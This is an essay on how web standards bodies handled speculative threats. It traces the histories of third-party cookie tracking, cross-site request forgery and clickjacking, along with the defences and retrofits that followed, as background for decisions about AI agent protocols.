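# When standards bodies should address speculative threats before deployment: the web's record and agent protocols

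## The two approaches and the web terms needed to compare them

Browsers, websites and other networked programs can work together because their makers follow shared technical standards, which describe how to write a page, how a browser requests it and how a server replies. A handful of organisations write these standards, and they often have to decide when to guard against a threat that is still speculative. The people drafting a feature can see how someone might abuse it, but nobody has done so yet because the feature is new or does not exist. Adding a protection now would mean more work for developers, fewer uses for the feature and perhaps fewer adopters. Waiting could be worse, because once millions of sites depend on the feature, a change may break them.

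Standards bodies have handled speculative threats in two ways. Under an adoption-first approach, they ship a simple design with few security requirements to gain users, then add protections once attacks or demand appear. Under a precautionary approach, they build in protection against a threat before deployment, even though nobody has observed an attack on the system. The same body may use different approaches for different features. Much of the web was built adoption-first, long enough ago that the results can now be assessed. The same choice now arises with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 so that AI applications could discover and use outside tools and data.

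### The argument for each approach

One argument for shipping first comes from *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008), written for the Internet Architecture Board. The board advises the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises the internet's protocols. In the paper's eight case studies, early success depended mostly on filling a real need and on letting people deploy the protocol piece by piece. Good design and security seemed to make little difference at that stage, since attackers often ignore a flaw until enough people use the protocol to make it a worthwhile target. The early web spread widely even though it had no way to keep a credit card number confidential and its basic login method sent passwords as readable text.

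The same case studies show the risk of insisting on the safest design from the start, since a stricter design protects few people if few deploy it. SSH, a tool for logging in to remote computers, let users accept an unverified server the first time they connected. Experts criticised this, but users liked it, and SSH beat alternatives that needed special key servers or shared keys set up in advance.

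Thaler and Aboba add, however, that flawed protocols tend to fail after becoming popular unless their design leaves room to fix the flaws later. Some early online multiplayer games, for example, did well at first and then failed because they could not stop cheating. Thaler and Aboba also looked only at whether protocols spread and lasted, not at how much their users lost along the way.

The main argument for precaution is that designs are harder to change late. The *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the security group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) that W3C has not endorsed, advises groups to start early because fixes take less work then, and to set out their reasoning while they can still change the design. The web has a further reason for caution, which is that people follow links to sites they know nothing about. W3C's *Web Platform Design Principles* (2020) therefore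 says that visiting a web page should be safe, and asks designers of new features to keep it safe.

### Threat models and speculative threats

A threat model is a written account of what a system's designers are defending, against whom, and on what assumptions. W3C defines an asset as something of value to one or more stakeholders, such as data, credentials or a reputation, and an assumption as a condition that must be true for the model to hold. In W3C's example of a payment feature, a user approves a $10 charge and the merchant later claims that the user approved $100. The assets are the user's money and the evidence of consent, the attacker is the merchant, and one assumption might be that the browser displays the true amount. For each assumption, it is also worth asking what would go wrong if it were false.

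Rescorla and Korver (2003), in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, define a threat model by the attacker's capabilities. Its purposes are to identify the threats that concern the designers and to put other threats explicitly out of scope. (An RFC is a document in the IETF's publication series, and every RFC must have a section on security.) Their standard model for the internet assumes that the computers at each end have not been compromised and that the attacker has nearly complete control of the network between them. That suits wiretapping and forged messages, but a group could apply the model carefully and still miss an important attacker on the web, the owner of a hostile site that the user has opened willingly. W3C's draft *Threat Model for the Web*, first published in May 2026, comes much closer to this problem, starting from the fact that a browser runs code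 on the user's own device from sites that nobody has vetted.

A threat is speculative if, at design time, nobody has observed an attack on the system that the body is standardising. This covers three quite different states of knowledge:

- Named, with a precedent elsewhere. The dishonest merchant in W3C's example belongs here, since people altered the amounts on paper cheques long before browsers handled payments.
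- Named, without a precedent. Cryptographers have described how a large quantum computer could break widely used forms of encryption, but nobody has yet shown a machine that can do it.
- Not named at all. In a case that Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), engineers gave a program a new permission and did not foresee that a user could turn it against the company's billing records.

The grade affects what a designer can reasonably do. If a threat has a precedent, the designer usually has a defence to copy and some idea of the damage. If nobody has named the threat, the designer cannot build a specific defence and can only limit what any one component may do and leave room for later repairs.

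### Four dates, and the problem of hindsight

Each web case has four dates: when the feature shipped, when someone first described the threat, when someone documented harm, and when the default behaviour changed, if it did. If the threat was described before the feature shipped, the designers went ahead despite an available warning. If it was described afterwards, they had no published warning to consult, and it is fair to judge them only on how they responded once they could have known.

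Without the dates, hindsight easily distorts judgment. A famous attack looks obvious to anyone who has already heard of it. People also remember the warnings that came true and forget the ones that did not, which makes precaution look wiser than it was. But the dates record only when something was published. An attack may have gone on for years before anyone wrote about it, and a warning may have circulated in private.

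Participants in standards work still disagree about how much a body can know about threats in advance. In March 2026 Tom Jones complained on W3C's public security mailing list that the demand for a threat analysis with each standard seemed to assume that the final word on threats "can be known at spec time". Sporny (2026) replied that nobody was claiming this. Jones (2026) suggested attaching to each standard an analysis that its maintainers could update without changing the specification, and another participant proposed a registry that could accept new threats after the working group had finished. Under either proposal, an early threat model would be a dated record of what people believed, and it is fair to judge the older cases by what people believed then too.

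### What a browser does when a page loads

Most of the web's security trouble comes from the way browsers assemble a page out of parts from different places.

1. The user clicks a link or types an address, and the browser sends a request to that server. If the server has previously stored a cookie (a small piece of data, often used to keep a user logged in) the browser normally sends it back with the request.
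2. The server returns a document written in HTML, the language of web pages.
3. The browser reads the document and sends a further request for each image, style sheet, script or embedded page that it names. Many of these sit on servers belonging to other companies.
4. The browser draws the page and runs the scripts, which can alter the page, read what the user types into it and send more requests.

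The site in the address bar is the first party. Any other site that supplies content to the page, or receives requests from it, is a third party.

Browsers separate sites by origin, which Barth (2011), in *The Web Origin Concept*, defines as the combination of scheme, host and port. All pages at https, example.com and port 443 share an origin, whatever the rest of the address. The same host under plain http is a different origin, and so is www.example.com. The scheme has to count because an attacker on the network can alter a page sent over unencrypted http, and could otherwise use it to access pages on the encrypted site. But if a university puts all its students' pages on one host, in separate folders, the pages share an origin and have no protection from each other. Barth calls the choice of origin as the unit of separation partly a historical artifact.

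Under the same-origin policy, a script from one origin may not read another origin's data. Wikipedia's article *Same-origin policy* traces the policy to Netscape Navigator 2 in 1995. Barth writes that it evolved "largely organically", and his specification of the origin concept appeared about sixteen years after Netscape's browser. Some browser makers had tried other models, such as tracking sensitive data as it moved through a page, but found them too hard to build at the time.

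The policy mostly restricts reading. A page may display an image from any other site, apply its style sheets, run its scripts and show its pages inside a frame, and it may send a form to any address. An imported script runs with the full authority of the page that imports it, so a site that loads another company's script trusts that company completely. Even when everything works as intended, these exceptions let a page learn a little about other sites, such as the height and width of an image. They are also hard to remove, because a browser that blocked every request from one origin to another would stop people from following links.

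A page on one site can therefore cause a request to another site without being able to read the reply, and the other server may still act on the request.

### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Ambient authority is permission that attaches to a request automatically, no matter who caused the request. A login cookie works this way when the browser adds it to any request to the bank, including one that another page triggered.

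The general problem is older than the web. Hardy tells a story, which he calls "nearly true", from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Engineers had given the compiler permission to write to its own system directory so that it could collect usage statistics there, but the directory also held the company's billing file. A user who had learned that file's name gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler could write to the directory and let it overwrite the billing records.

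The system never checked the user's own authority. The compiler held authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and it had no way to indicate which one it was using. A program tricked into using its own permissions in this way is called a confused deputy. A browser can be tricked the same way because it holds the user's logins and follows instructions from any page the user opens.

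In Hardy's account, the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong later, when the engineers added the permission. Noticing this would have required re-examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it, so that users could hand over only access they already had. His company sold an operating system built on capabilities, so his enthusiasm for them calls for some caution, but his account of the failure does not depend on the product.

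### Who decides

The IETF standardises the protocols that carry data between machines, including HTTP, the web's transfer protocol, and the rules for cookies. W3C publishes specifications for many browser features, all of which its Technical Architecture Group reviews (Lafon). HTML itself belongs to WHATWG, the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group. Anyone may propose a change to it, but WHATWG's *Steering Group Agreement* (2017) gives a steering group the final say, and only companies that build a core browser engine and distribute it widely may join. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla founded the steering group and are still its only members. For larger features, WHATWG (2025) also offers an optional path from stage 0, a bare description of a problem, to stage 4, a finished part of the standard. Each stage requires more agreement from the editors and from those who would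 build the feature.

A written standard binds only those who implement it. *IETF Mission Statement* (Alvestrand, 2004) makes clear that the IETF does not try to mandate or police the use of its standards, and *There Are No Standards Police* (Nottingham, 2024) reports that IETF participants regularly have to remind newcomers of this. Browser makers do ignore text they dislike or have no time for. WHATWG's *Improving interoperability* (2017) mentions two programming interfaces for tables that were in the standard for a decade without anyone implementing them.

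Nottingham sees voluntary adoption as a virtue because the standards process does not have to get everything right, and most weak proposals are never widely adopted. The market does some of the testing, but it tests demand. If Thaler and Aboba are right that security has little to do with early uptake, an unsafe feature will pass as easily as a safe one. Browser makers hold most of the power over defaults, but it is unevenly divided among them. Chrome carried about 69% of human web traffic in mid-2026, according to Cloudflare data in TechnologyChecker's *Chrome Market Share Q3 2026* (2026).

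### Lock-in and retrofit

Lock-in occurs when changing a design would break so much deployed software that its maintainers will not make the change. The threshold can be very low. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, treats a change that affects 0.1% of page views as large and one that affects 0.001% as small but not trivial. Chrome users view around 771 billion pages a month, so 0.001% is more than seven million page views a month. Even a change that seems harmless can break too much. In 2007 WHATWG changed how browsers should write out one kind of text block, adding a single newline. Mozilla's engine adopted the change in 2016, but it was incompatible with existing pages, so Mozilla removed it. Many of those pages have no one left to update them.

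A retrofit is a protection added after deployment, under the constraint that existing software must keep working. Hardy saw the effect of this constraint at Tymshare. Each time the company tightened its rules for opening files, legitimate programs broke, and each time it loosened them, secure programs became insecure, until the rule for opening one file needed fourteen logical operators. Browser makers remove features in stages. Chrome for Developers' *Feature deprecation and removal in Chrome* describes the steps: warn developers, switch the feature off by default, let sites that still need it apply for a temporary exception, and delete the code once they have stopped relying on it. That can take years, so the first retrofit is often a simpler one, an opt-in protection that works only where a site or developer switches it on. It breaks nothing, and it helps the first site to use it without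 waiting for anyone else, a property Thaler and Aboba found important to early success. All other sites keep the old default, including those whose owners don't know about the danger.

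## Cookies, 1994 to 2026

HTTP handles each request independently of earlier ones. That made early browsers and servers easy to write, but it gave online shops no way to keep track of a customer's basket. Some developers stored the basket in the page's address or in hidden form fields, but pressing the Back button undid the customer's latest choices, and customers could edit the values themselves. Recognising customers by their internet address also worked poorly, because everyone behind a company's proxy server shared one address.

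Lou Montulli, a programmer at Netscape, wrote the specification for cookies in response to a customer's request. Netscape shipped them in September 1994 in the first public version of its Navigator browser, though few people noticed at the time.

### How a cookie works

1. A user opens a page at shop.example. The server's reply includes a line such as "Set-Cookie: SID=31d4", where SID is a name the site has chosen and 31d4 is its value.
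2. The browser stores the name and value, along with the host that sent them.
3. On every later request to that host, the browser adds the line "Cookie: SID=31d4".
4. The server looks up 31d4 in its own records and finds the customer's basket, or the account the customer has logged in to.

The server can set attributes that change how the browser handles a cookie. Domain lets several servers share a cookie, so that a company's shop and its payment server can both recognise a customer. Path limits the cookie to part of a site, Expires keeps it after the browser closes, and Secure restricts it to encrypted connections.

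Cookies are a form of ambient authority. The browser attaches the shop's cookie to a request whether it comes from the user's click or from an image tag that a stranger placed on an unrelated page. Both tracking and request forgery depend on this.

The scope of cookies also caused trouble. Montulli designed them before the same-origin policy existed and tied them to host names, so they ignore the port and, unless the developer adds Secure, the scheme. *Cookies*, the revised specification (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2025), describes how this exposes a user who reads email over an encrypted connection. An attacker on the network can intercept any unencrypted request the browser makes and redirect it to the mail server's plain http address. The browser then sends the login cookie in readable text, even if the mail server accepts only encrypted connections. Secure prevents this, but an attacker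 can still forge an unencrypted reply that plants a cookie, and the mail server cannot distinguish that cookie from its own.

A server receives only a cookie's name and value, not its attributes, so the later fix puts the guarantee in the name. Browsers reject a cookie whose name begins with "__Secure-" unless it has the Secure attribute and comes from a secure page. Some servers ignore capitalisation, so an attacker could plant a cookie called "__SeCuRe-SID" to impersonate "__Secure-SID". Browsers must now ignore case when they check the prefix. The protection covers only cookies that a site chooses to name this way.

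### The attempt to refuse third-party cookies

In April 1995 people on a web developers' mailing list began discussing how a server could follow a visitor from page to page. Brian Behlendorf wanted the browser to create the identifier, so that users would control it. David Kristol of Bell Labs proposed a mechanism called State-Info, which resembled a cookie but went back only to the server that sent it. Montulli proposed essentially Netscape's design. That December the IETF's HTTP working group asked the interested parties to agree on a single mechanism, and Kristol led the small group that took this on.

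The group at first preferred a new, simpler mechanism. But Netscape's cookies had been public for about fifteen months, and browsers and sites were already using them. Anything new would have to work alongside cookies, so the group chose Netscape's mechanism.

Late in December 1995 the group began to worry that cookies attached to images could be used to follow people around the web. Koen Holtman, a Dutch member, had worked out how. Suppose a news site and a recipe site both show adverts from ads.example. When the browser fetches the advert on the news site, ads.example sends a cookie with it. When the user opens the recipe site, the browser fetches another advert and returns the cookie, usually with a header that names the page the user is reading. Over time ads.example builds a list of pages the user has read, though the user has never knowingly visited ads.example. If the user gives a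 name and address to any of these sites, someone can link them to the list.

The group's February 1996 draft called such requests "unverifiable transactions" because the user had no chance to see the address before the browser contacted it. Under the draft, browsers could not accept or send cookies in these requests. Browser makers could offer a setting that allowed these cookies, as long as it was off by default.

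This was precaution in the strict sense. The group was dimly aware of advertising networks, and DoubleClick, which became a prominent one, had incorporated only in January 1996. When asked whether he knew of any actual privacy violations, Kristol had to say no. The group acted on Holtman's reasoning and on the likely expectations of European users, whose governments had adopted a directive in October 1995 that called for informed consent before anyone collected personal data.

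The text of the cookie standard, RFC 2109, was essentially complete by July 1996, but the IETF did not publish it until February 1997. Part of the delay came from the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves IETF standards and wanted stricter wording. In the meantime, Microsoft's Internet Explorer had become a serious competitor to Navigator, online shops had invested in software that used Netscape's cookies, and advertising networks had become common.

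### The dispute over the default

The advertising networks objected strongly. Many had built their businesses on third-party cookies and had not known that the IETF was writing a standard that affected them, although its process was open. In March 1997 Dwight Merriman of DoubleClick argued that switching the cookies off by default was "basically equivalent to not allowing them at all", since 99% of people would never change the setting. Dan Jaye pointed to a growing number of legitimate uses that did not invade anyone's privacy. Yaron Goland of Microsoft thought that small sites that depended on advertising might close, making the web less diverse.

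Supporters of the rule replied that a network could still show adverts, but could not choose them according to what a person had read on other sites. Holtman argued that the rule removed behaviour "contrary to the privacy expectations of the user" and was not meant to make the web private in general.

Merriman was right that users rarely change defaults. In 2001 the analytics firm WebSideStory examined more than a billion page views and found that users had rejected fewer than 1% of cookies. But this finding supports both sides, because if hardly anyone changes a setting, leaving third-party cookies on makes the choice for users just as much as turning them off does.

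Another objection was that the rule would not work. Benjamin Franz argued in 1996 that sites had many covert ways to share information about visitors, so if the standard closed off the visible way, sites would use those instead and users would feel safer than they were.

The browser makers also had technical complaints, some of them well founded. RFC 2109 added attributes to Netscape's existing header on the assumption that older browsers would ignore them. Holtman found that Internet Explorer treated the last attribute it did not recognise as the cookie itself. In his test, it discarded the cookie's real name and value and sent back "Max-Age=15552000", the attribute meant to set the cookie's lifetime. Internet Explorer had 20 to 30% of the market and was growing, so the group had to move the new attributes into a separate header, Set-Cookie2. Sites that adopted it would have to send both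 headers for years with little benefit, and browser makers had little reason to support it until many sites used it. Goland also argued that the IETF should not dictate a browser's user interface.

The group had also made a mistake in the privacy rule. Read literally, RFC 2109 blocked cookies on embedded images in cases the group had meant to allow. Even its fiercest critics had not noticed how strict it was.

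Jaye suggested a compromise called certified cookies. An auditor would certify how a company used the information it collected, the company would send the certificate with its cookie, and the browser would accept or reject the cookie according to the user's preferences. The group welcomed the idea as an addition, but did not want to hold up the main standard for it. By August 1997 the discussion had stopped making progress, so Kristol removed the privacy rules until the group had agreed on everything else. When he put them back in February 1998, nobody commented. The IESG then held the document for about two years until it had separate guidelines on using cookies, and published it as RFC 2965 in October 2000.

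Participants had told the working group in 1997 that neither Netscape nor Microsoft would implement the revision. Both companies left third-party cookies on by default, though Netscape added a setting to turn them off. Kristol argued that because the two companies gave browsers away and sold server software, they listened to their paying business customers, who wanted targeted advertising. He was not a neutral observer, but no technical obstacle explains why neither company changed the default. The compatibility bug concerned the new attributes, and a browser could have refused third-party cookies without supporting any of them.

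The threat became real in January 2000, nine months before RFC 2965 appeared. DoubleClick had merged with Abacus Direct, which held marketing databases, and news reports revealed that DoubleClick had compiled profiles of 100,000 people without their knowledge and intended to sell the profiles. A federal investigation followed.

The IETF eventually gave up trying to change cookies through its standards. RFC 6265, written by Barth in 2011, replaced RFC 2965, dropped Set-Cookie2 and described cookies as browsers actually handled them. It let each browser maker set its own policy on third-party cookies.

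### Request forgery

A cookie that identifies a logged-in user also gives other sites a way to act in that user's name. Suppose someone logs in to a bank and then opens a hostile page in another tab. A script on that page submits a hidden form to the bank's money transfer page, with the attacker's account number filled in. The browser attaches the bank's cookie, so the bank sees a valid login and makes the payment. The attack works even though the hostile page cannot read the bank's reply.

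This is cross-site request forgery, the web's version of the confused deputy. Bingler and colleagues trace it to the way cookies separate designation from authorisation. The address in the request, which the attacker controls, designates what to act on, while the cookie supplies the permission. They suggest a remedy like the one Hardy favoured, in this case an address that itself contains a secret, but add that it is not a complete solution.

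Hardy had described the general problem six years before cookies existed. Kristol's group came close to describing the web version in its 1996 draft. The group warned that hostile sites could use embedded requests to continue a user's session with another site, and that this could be "a security problem" as well as a privacy one. Peter Watkins gave the attack its present name on the security mailing list Bugtraq in June 2001. In January 2008 the security company Symantec reported that criminals were using it in Mexico. They sent emails with image tags that made the reader's browser reconfigure the home router, so that anyone who later typed a certain bank's address reached a fake site. The trick was the same, although the permission came from being on the home network rather than from a cookie.

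Until browsers changed, every site had to defend itself against forged requests. The usual method is a token, a secret random value that the site puts in each of its forms and checks when a form comes back. The same-origin policy stops other sites from reading the token, so they cannot forge a complete request. Developers must also ensure that fetching an address never changes anything, since any page can make a browser fetch an address. These defenses are not difficult, but they have to cover every form and action, and one omission is enough for an attacker. Browsers later introduced preflight requests, but these cover only some kinds of request and not ordinary forms.

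### The SameSite attribute

Browser makers' main retrofit is an attribute called SameSite, which lets a server tell the browser to take account of where a request came from. It has three settings:

- Strict: the browser never sends the cookie with a request that another site caused.
- Lax: the browser sends it when the user follows a link from another site, but not with embedded images or frames, or with forms that submit data.
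- None: the browser sends it everywhere, as before.

Strict is the safest setting, but it confuses people. A user who follows a webmail link to a work project arrives without the login cookie, and the project site responds as if the page did not exist. Bingler and colleagues suggest giving each user two cookies, a Lax one for reading and a Strict one for changing anything. The user may also reload the page. If the browser treated the reload as a request from the site itself, it would send the cookie it had just withheld, possibly as part of a hostile request. Browsers therefore have to record how the user first reached the page.

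To apply any of this, the browser must also know which hosts belong to the same site, a problem Kristol's group had been unable to solve. Names alone do not show this, because one company may own both product.example.com and v1.product.example.com, while shop1.mall.com and shop2.mall.com may belong to rival tenants. Netscape had relied on counting the dots in the name. Browsers now use the Public Suffix List, which Mozilla maintains, to identify the suffixes under which separate owners register names. An out-of-date copy can let cookies leak between unrelated sites.

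Chrome supported SameSite from 2016, but applied it only to cookies that set it. In February 2020 Chrome began treating cookies with no SameSite setting as Lax, and required any cookie marked None to be Secure. Google paused the rollout in April to avoid breaking banking, grocery, government and health sites early in the covid-19 pandemic, and resumed it in July.

Even Lax was too strict to be the default without an exception. Some login systems finish by sending a form from the login provider back to the original site. If the form arrives without a cookie that the site set moments earlier, the login fails and the user has no way to recover. Chrome therefore sends cookies less than two minutes old with such forms, even though Lax would withhold them. The specification calls this exception "a temporary, transitional measure", but it was still there in December 2025. An attacker can exploit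 it if the victim has only just received a login cookie, so Bingler and colleagues still urge sites to keep using tokens.

The new default makes cookies safer even on sites whose owners do nothing, unlike tokens and opt-in attributes, which owners have to add. It does little to prevent tracking, because the server chooses the setting and an advertising network can mark its cookies `SameSite=None`.

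### Chrome's plan to remove third-party cookies

Apple's Safari has restricted third-party cookies since its first release in 2003. A company could not set one if the user had never visited its site, but a company the user had visited could still use its cookies on other sites. In 2017 Apple added Intelligent Tracking Prevention to deal with those companies. Poulton, in *Paid Media Updates*, a marketing agency's newsletter, dates the modern story from that change, although the argument over cookies was by then more than twenty years old. Since March 2020 Safari has blocked all third-party cookies by default, except where a site asks for access and the browser grants it. Mozilla's Firefox began blocking cookies from known trackers by default in 2019. In 2022 it began to partition the rest, so that an advert on a news site and an advert on a recipe site get separate cookies even if they come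 from the same company.

In January 2020 Google announced that Chrome would phase out third-party cookies within two years. Unlike Apple and Mozilla, Google earned most of its money from advertising, and it had bought DoubleClick in 2008. It wanted replacements in place first, and had started the Privacy Sandbox project in 2019 to design them. One of these, the Topics API, had the browser work out a user's interests on the device, so that advertisers could target an interest without tracking the individual. Another measured whether adverts led to purchases.

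Rivals feared that Google would remove a tool they depended on while keeping its own detailed knowledge of people who used its services. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated, and in February 2022 it accepted Google's legally binding promise to design Privacy Sandbox without favouring its own advertising business (*Decision to accept commitments offered by Google*, 2022). The CMA (2025) later argued that without this oversight, the original plan could have weakened competition and harmed consumers, who ultimately pay for online advertising. Kristol's group had argued about privacy and advertising revenue, but it had not had to consider that one browser maker might also be the largest seller of adverts.

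Google postponed Chrome's phase-out of third-party cookies from 2022 to 2023, then to 2024 and then to 2025. Winaero's *Google turns off key Privacy Sandbox technologies* (2025) attributes the delays to resistance from advertisers and slow uptake of the replacements. In January 2024 Chrome turned off third-party cookies for 1% of its users as a test. Google never expanded the test, and *Google ends third-party cookie phaseout plans*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority had ordered a pause over its competition concerns. In July 2024 Google dropped the phase-out and proposed asking users to choose instead. On 22 April 2025 it dropped that proposal too. In *Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome* (2025), Chavez, the Google vice president in charge of the project, cited "divergent perspectives"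 among publishers, developers, regulators and advertisers. Chrome would keep the existing setting deep in its privacy menu and continue to block third-party cookies by default only in Incognito, its private browsing mode.

The replacements then lost their purpose. On 17 October 2025 Google announced that it would retire most of Privacy Sandbox, including Topics, and the same day the CMA (2025) released Google from its promises. Google gave "low levels of adoption" as the reason, according to PPC Land's *Chrome kills most Privacy Sandbox technologies after adoption fails*. *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, the Chromium developers' notice about Topics, puts its use at 13% of page loads, far above the level at which Chromium normally treats a change as large. But pages still work without Topics, and advertisers could go back to the cookies it was meant to replace. The developers also noted that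 no other browser engine had shown interest in adopting Topics.

At the end of 2026, a person's exposure to third-party tracking cookies depends on the browser, and Chrome, the most widely used, still accepts them by default. The written standard does not settle the matter either. The IESG approved a revised specification, rfc6265bis, on 2 December 2025 (IESG, *Protocol Action*, 2025), but it was still in the editor's queue in late November 2026 (IETF, *HTTP (httpbis)*), so RFC 6265 of 2011 is still the published standard. Van Kesteren and Hofmann (2026), who work for Apple and Google, are editing a further revision, *Cookies*. They think it is too early to declare consensus on how to limit tracking, and they describe browsers' current restrictions as experiments. They recommend that browser makers restrict third-party cookies as far as compatibility allows, which is weaker than the rule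 in RFC 2109.

### Four dates, and whether 1994 was the moment

| | Tracking by third-party cookies | Cross-site request forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Feature shipped | September 1994 | September 1994 |
| Threat first described | February 1996, in the IETF draft | 1988 in general form; June 2001 under its present name |
| Harm documented | January 2000 | January 2008 |
| Default changed | Safari in 2020, after partial limits from 2003; Firefox in stages, 2019 and 2022; Chrome not at all | Chrome in 2020, with an exception for new cookies |

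Netscape could have blocked third-party cookies in 1994 with little work. When Navigator fetched an image, it already had the addresses of both the page and the image, so it only needed to compare them. A crude comparison would have caused trouble for companies that spread one site across several host names, but few such sites existed. Little else would have broken, because nobody had yet built an advertising network, a comment widget or a shared login on third-party cookies.

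But nobody had described the threat in 1994, so 1996 is a fairer test. By that spring, a warning existed, a public draft contained the remedy, and DoubleClick was a few weeks old. Netscape dominated the market and had Montulli in the group that wrote the rule. Netscape could have changed its default then with little harm to existing businesses.

The larger drawbacks would have come later, and they are hard to measure. Shared logins and embedded widgets would have needed other designs, or permission from the user. Sites that depended on targeted adverts would have earned less, though nobody can say how much, since advertisers would also have had less choice about where to spend. Some tracking would have moved to other methods, as Franz predicted, and van Kesteren and Hofmann agree that restricting cookies alone is not enough. Netscape might also have lost business to Microsoft if Internet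 Explorer had kept the cookies on. Safari shipped with a partial restriction and lasted, which is mildly reassuring, but it was a small browser whose users advertisers could do without.

Enforcing the 1996 rule would also have had a security benefit that hardly anyone considered at the time. The rule covered sending cookies as well as accepting them, so a hostile page could not have used a hidden image or frame to make requests under a user's login at another site. Forged forms that replaced the whole page might still have worked, but sites would have had fewer forms of the attack to defend against, five years before Watkins named it cross-site request forgery.

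## Pages inside other pages, 1996 to 2026

A forged request reaches another site without the user seeing anything. Frames made a different attack possible, in which the user means to click on one page but the click goes to another.

Netscape introduced frames in Navigator 2, and Microsoft added the inline frame, or iframe, in Internet Explorer 3 in 1996. A frame is a rectangle within a page that displays another complete page. The outer page's author specifies an address, which may belong to any site, and the browser loads it into the rectangle. For most of the web's history the browser also sent that site's cookies, so a shop's page could appear inside an unrelated site's page with the customer already logged in. The same-origin policy stops the outer page from reading the frame's contents, but the outer page still controls the frame's size, position and transparency, and what surrounds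 it. Until 2009, site owners had no way to tell browsers not to display their pages in frames.

### How clickjacking works

Suppose a user has logged in to a shop that sells books with a single click.

1. The user opens a hostile page that offers a game with a Play button.
2. The hostile page loads the shop's real page in an iframe, makes the iframe completely transparent and places it over the game, so that the invisible Buy button covers Play.
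3. The user clicks Play. The browser gives the click to the uppermost element, which is the shop's page.
4. The shop's page sends an ordinary order with the user's login, and the shop accepts it.

The tokens that stop request forgery don't stop clickjacking, because the order comes from the shop's own form and includes the correct token. Rydstedt, Bursztein and colleagues (2010), in *Busting Frame Busting*, class clickjacking as another case of the confused deputy. They also distinguish it from phishing, since the user never types a password into a fake site. The attacker needs only a live login and can keep using it until it expires.

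### The 2002 report to Mozilla

The earliest known warning reached Mozilla, the project that later produced Firefox, in June 2002. Mozilla had recently begun to let the outer page show through any framed page that set no background. Jesse Ruderman's *iframe content background defaults to transparent* argued that a hostile page could frame a site such as Amazon and mix in its own text. For example, it might promise beside Amazon's real donation button that Amazon would refund a $5 donation, and users might not notice the missing money for months. Ruderman wanted frames to be transparent only where the framed page asked for it. He wanted the change made before sites came to rely on the new behaviour, because Mozilla might later be "not able to fix the browser without breaking existing sites".

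The developer assigned to the report, roc, replied that "Transparent IFRAME backgrounds have no effect on security". A hostile page could already put its own elements in front of a frame or copy Amazon's design, and "users must not trust IFRAMEd content in untrusted sites". Ruderman answered that a click in the real Amazon frame takes effect under the user's login. Roc granted that he could imagine such an attack on eBay, where someone might cover an item's description to attract a higher bid.

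Ruderman suggested that the browser grey out any partly covered frame and ignore clicks on it, but roc pointed out that many sites had menus that dropped down over adverts in frames. Roc suggested blocking either all frames from other sites or only encrypted ones. Ruderman objected that blocking only encrypted frames would push sites away from encryption. Another participant wrote, "We should fix the wider problem, if there really is one." Mozilla kept the report closed as invalid.

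Roc had a reasonable case against Ruderman's specific fix. It would not have prevented clickjacking, because an attacker can make a whole frame invisible whatever its background. Ruderman's main example, Amazon's donation box, also turned out to be an image, so it was not a real case. But the discussion contained nearly everything the attack needs: a real page, a live login and a misled click. Roc even remarked that elements underneath a frame never receive mouse clicks, and took this as a reason to worry less about them. Clickjacking depends on that behaviour, because the decoy lies underneath and the click goes to the hidden page. Every remedy they considered would have applied to all frames from other sites, and nobody suggested letting a site refuse to be framed.

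### From a theory to an attack

In April 2006, Mozilla's *Spoofing with translucent windows* described a related fault that made some windows see-through, so an attacker could trick people into operating parts of the browser they could not see. Mozilla fixed the fault but did not change how it handled framed pages.

In 2008 security researchers Robert Hansen and Jeremiah Grossman rediscovered the attack and named it clickjacking. One of their targets was the settings panel of Adobe's Flash plug-in, where hijacked clicks could switch on a visitor's webcam. Someone then thanked Ruderman in a comment on his old report, adding that he did not blame Mozilla, since the idea may have seemed "very strange / far-fetched" in 2002.

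An early case of real abuse came within months, in February 2009, when a link labelled "Don't Click" spread across Twitter. The linked page loaded Twitter's own posting form invisibly over a button, so everyone who pressed the button while logged in posted the link again. This did little damage, but it showed that an attacker could make large numbers of people act without knowing it.

### Scripts that tried to break out

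Site owners at first defended themselves with scripts known as frame busting. The basic version checks whether the page is inside a frame and, if so, replaces the outer page with itself:

`if (top != self) top.location = self.location;`

Some sites used such scripts for reasons other than security. PPC Land's *Google's AI Mode in Chrome is doing what iframes couldn't* describes publishers who used them because other sites were putting their own branding and menus around the publishers' articles.

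Rydstedt and colleagues looked for frame busting on the 500 most visited sites in 2010. Six of the top ten used it, as did 37% of the top 100, but only 14% of the whole list. The researchers found a way past every script. Several of their methods turned one of the browser's own safety features against the site:

- Chrome and Internet Explorer 8 disabled a script if its text also appeared in the page's address, because that can be a sign that an attacker has injected it. An attacker could therefore copy part of the frame-busting script into the address, and the browser would disable the genuine one.
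- Some scripts redirected only the page immediately around them. If the attacker used two frames, one inside the other, browsers blocked the redirect as a security violation.
- The new sandbox attribute let an outer page switch off scripts in a frame, including the script that was supposed to break out of it.
- A browser asks for confirmation when a page objects to being closed. The attacker could make it ask "Do you want to exit PayPal?", and a user who thought they were on PayPal would probably stay.

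Scripts meant to let partners frame a site had further flaws. U.S. Bank's script accepted any domain containing the letters "usbank", including that of Husbanken, the Norwegian state housing bank. Most sites also left their mobile versions, which often shared a login with the main site, unprotected against framing.

Rydstedt and colleagues proposed a better script, which hides the whole page until it confirms that the page is not inside a frame. If an attacker blocks the script, the user sees a blank page. They offered the script as a stopgap and warned that it might already be vulnerable to attacks they did not know about.

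### Headers that let a site refuse

In January 2009, Microsoft announced a more reliable defence for Internet Explorer 8, a line called X-Frame-Options that the server adds to its reply. DENY forbids all framing, and SAMEORIGIN allows it only within the same site. The browser enforces the rule itself, so the outer page has no script to disable. Other browser makers copied it quickly, and by June 2010 the latest version of every major browser except Firefox supported it. Sites adopted it more slowly, and only three of the 500 in the survey by Rydstedt and colleagues sent it.

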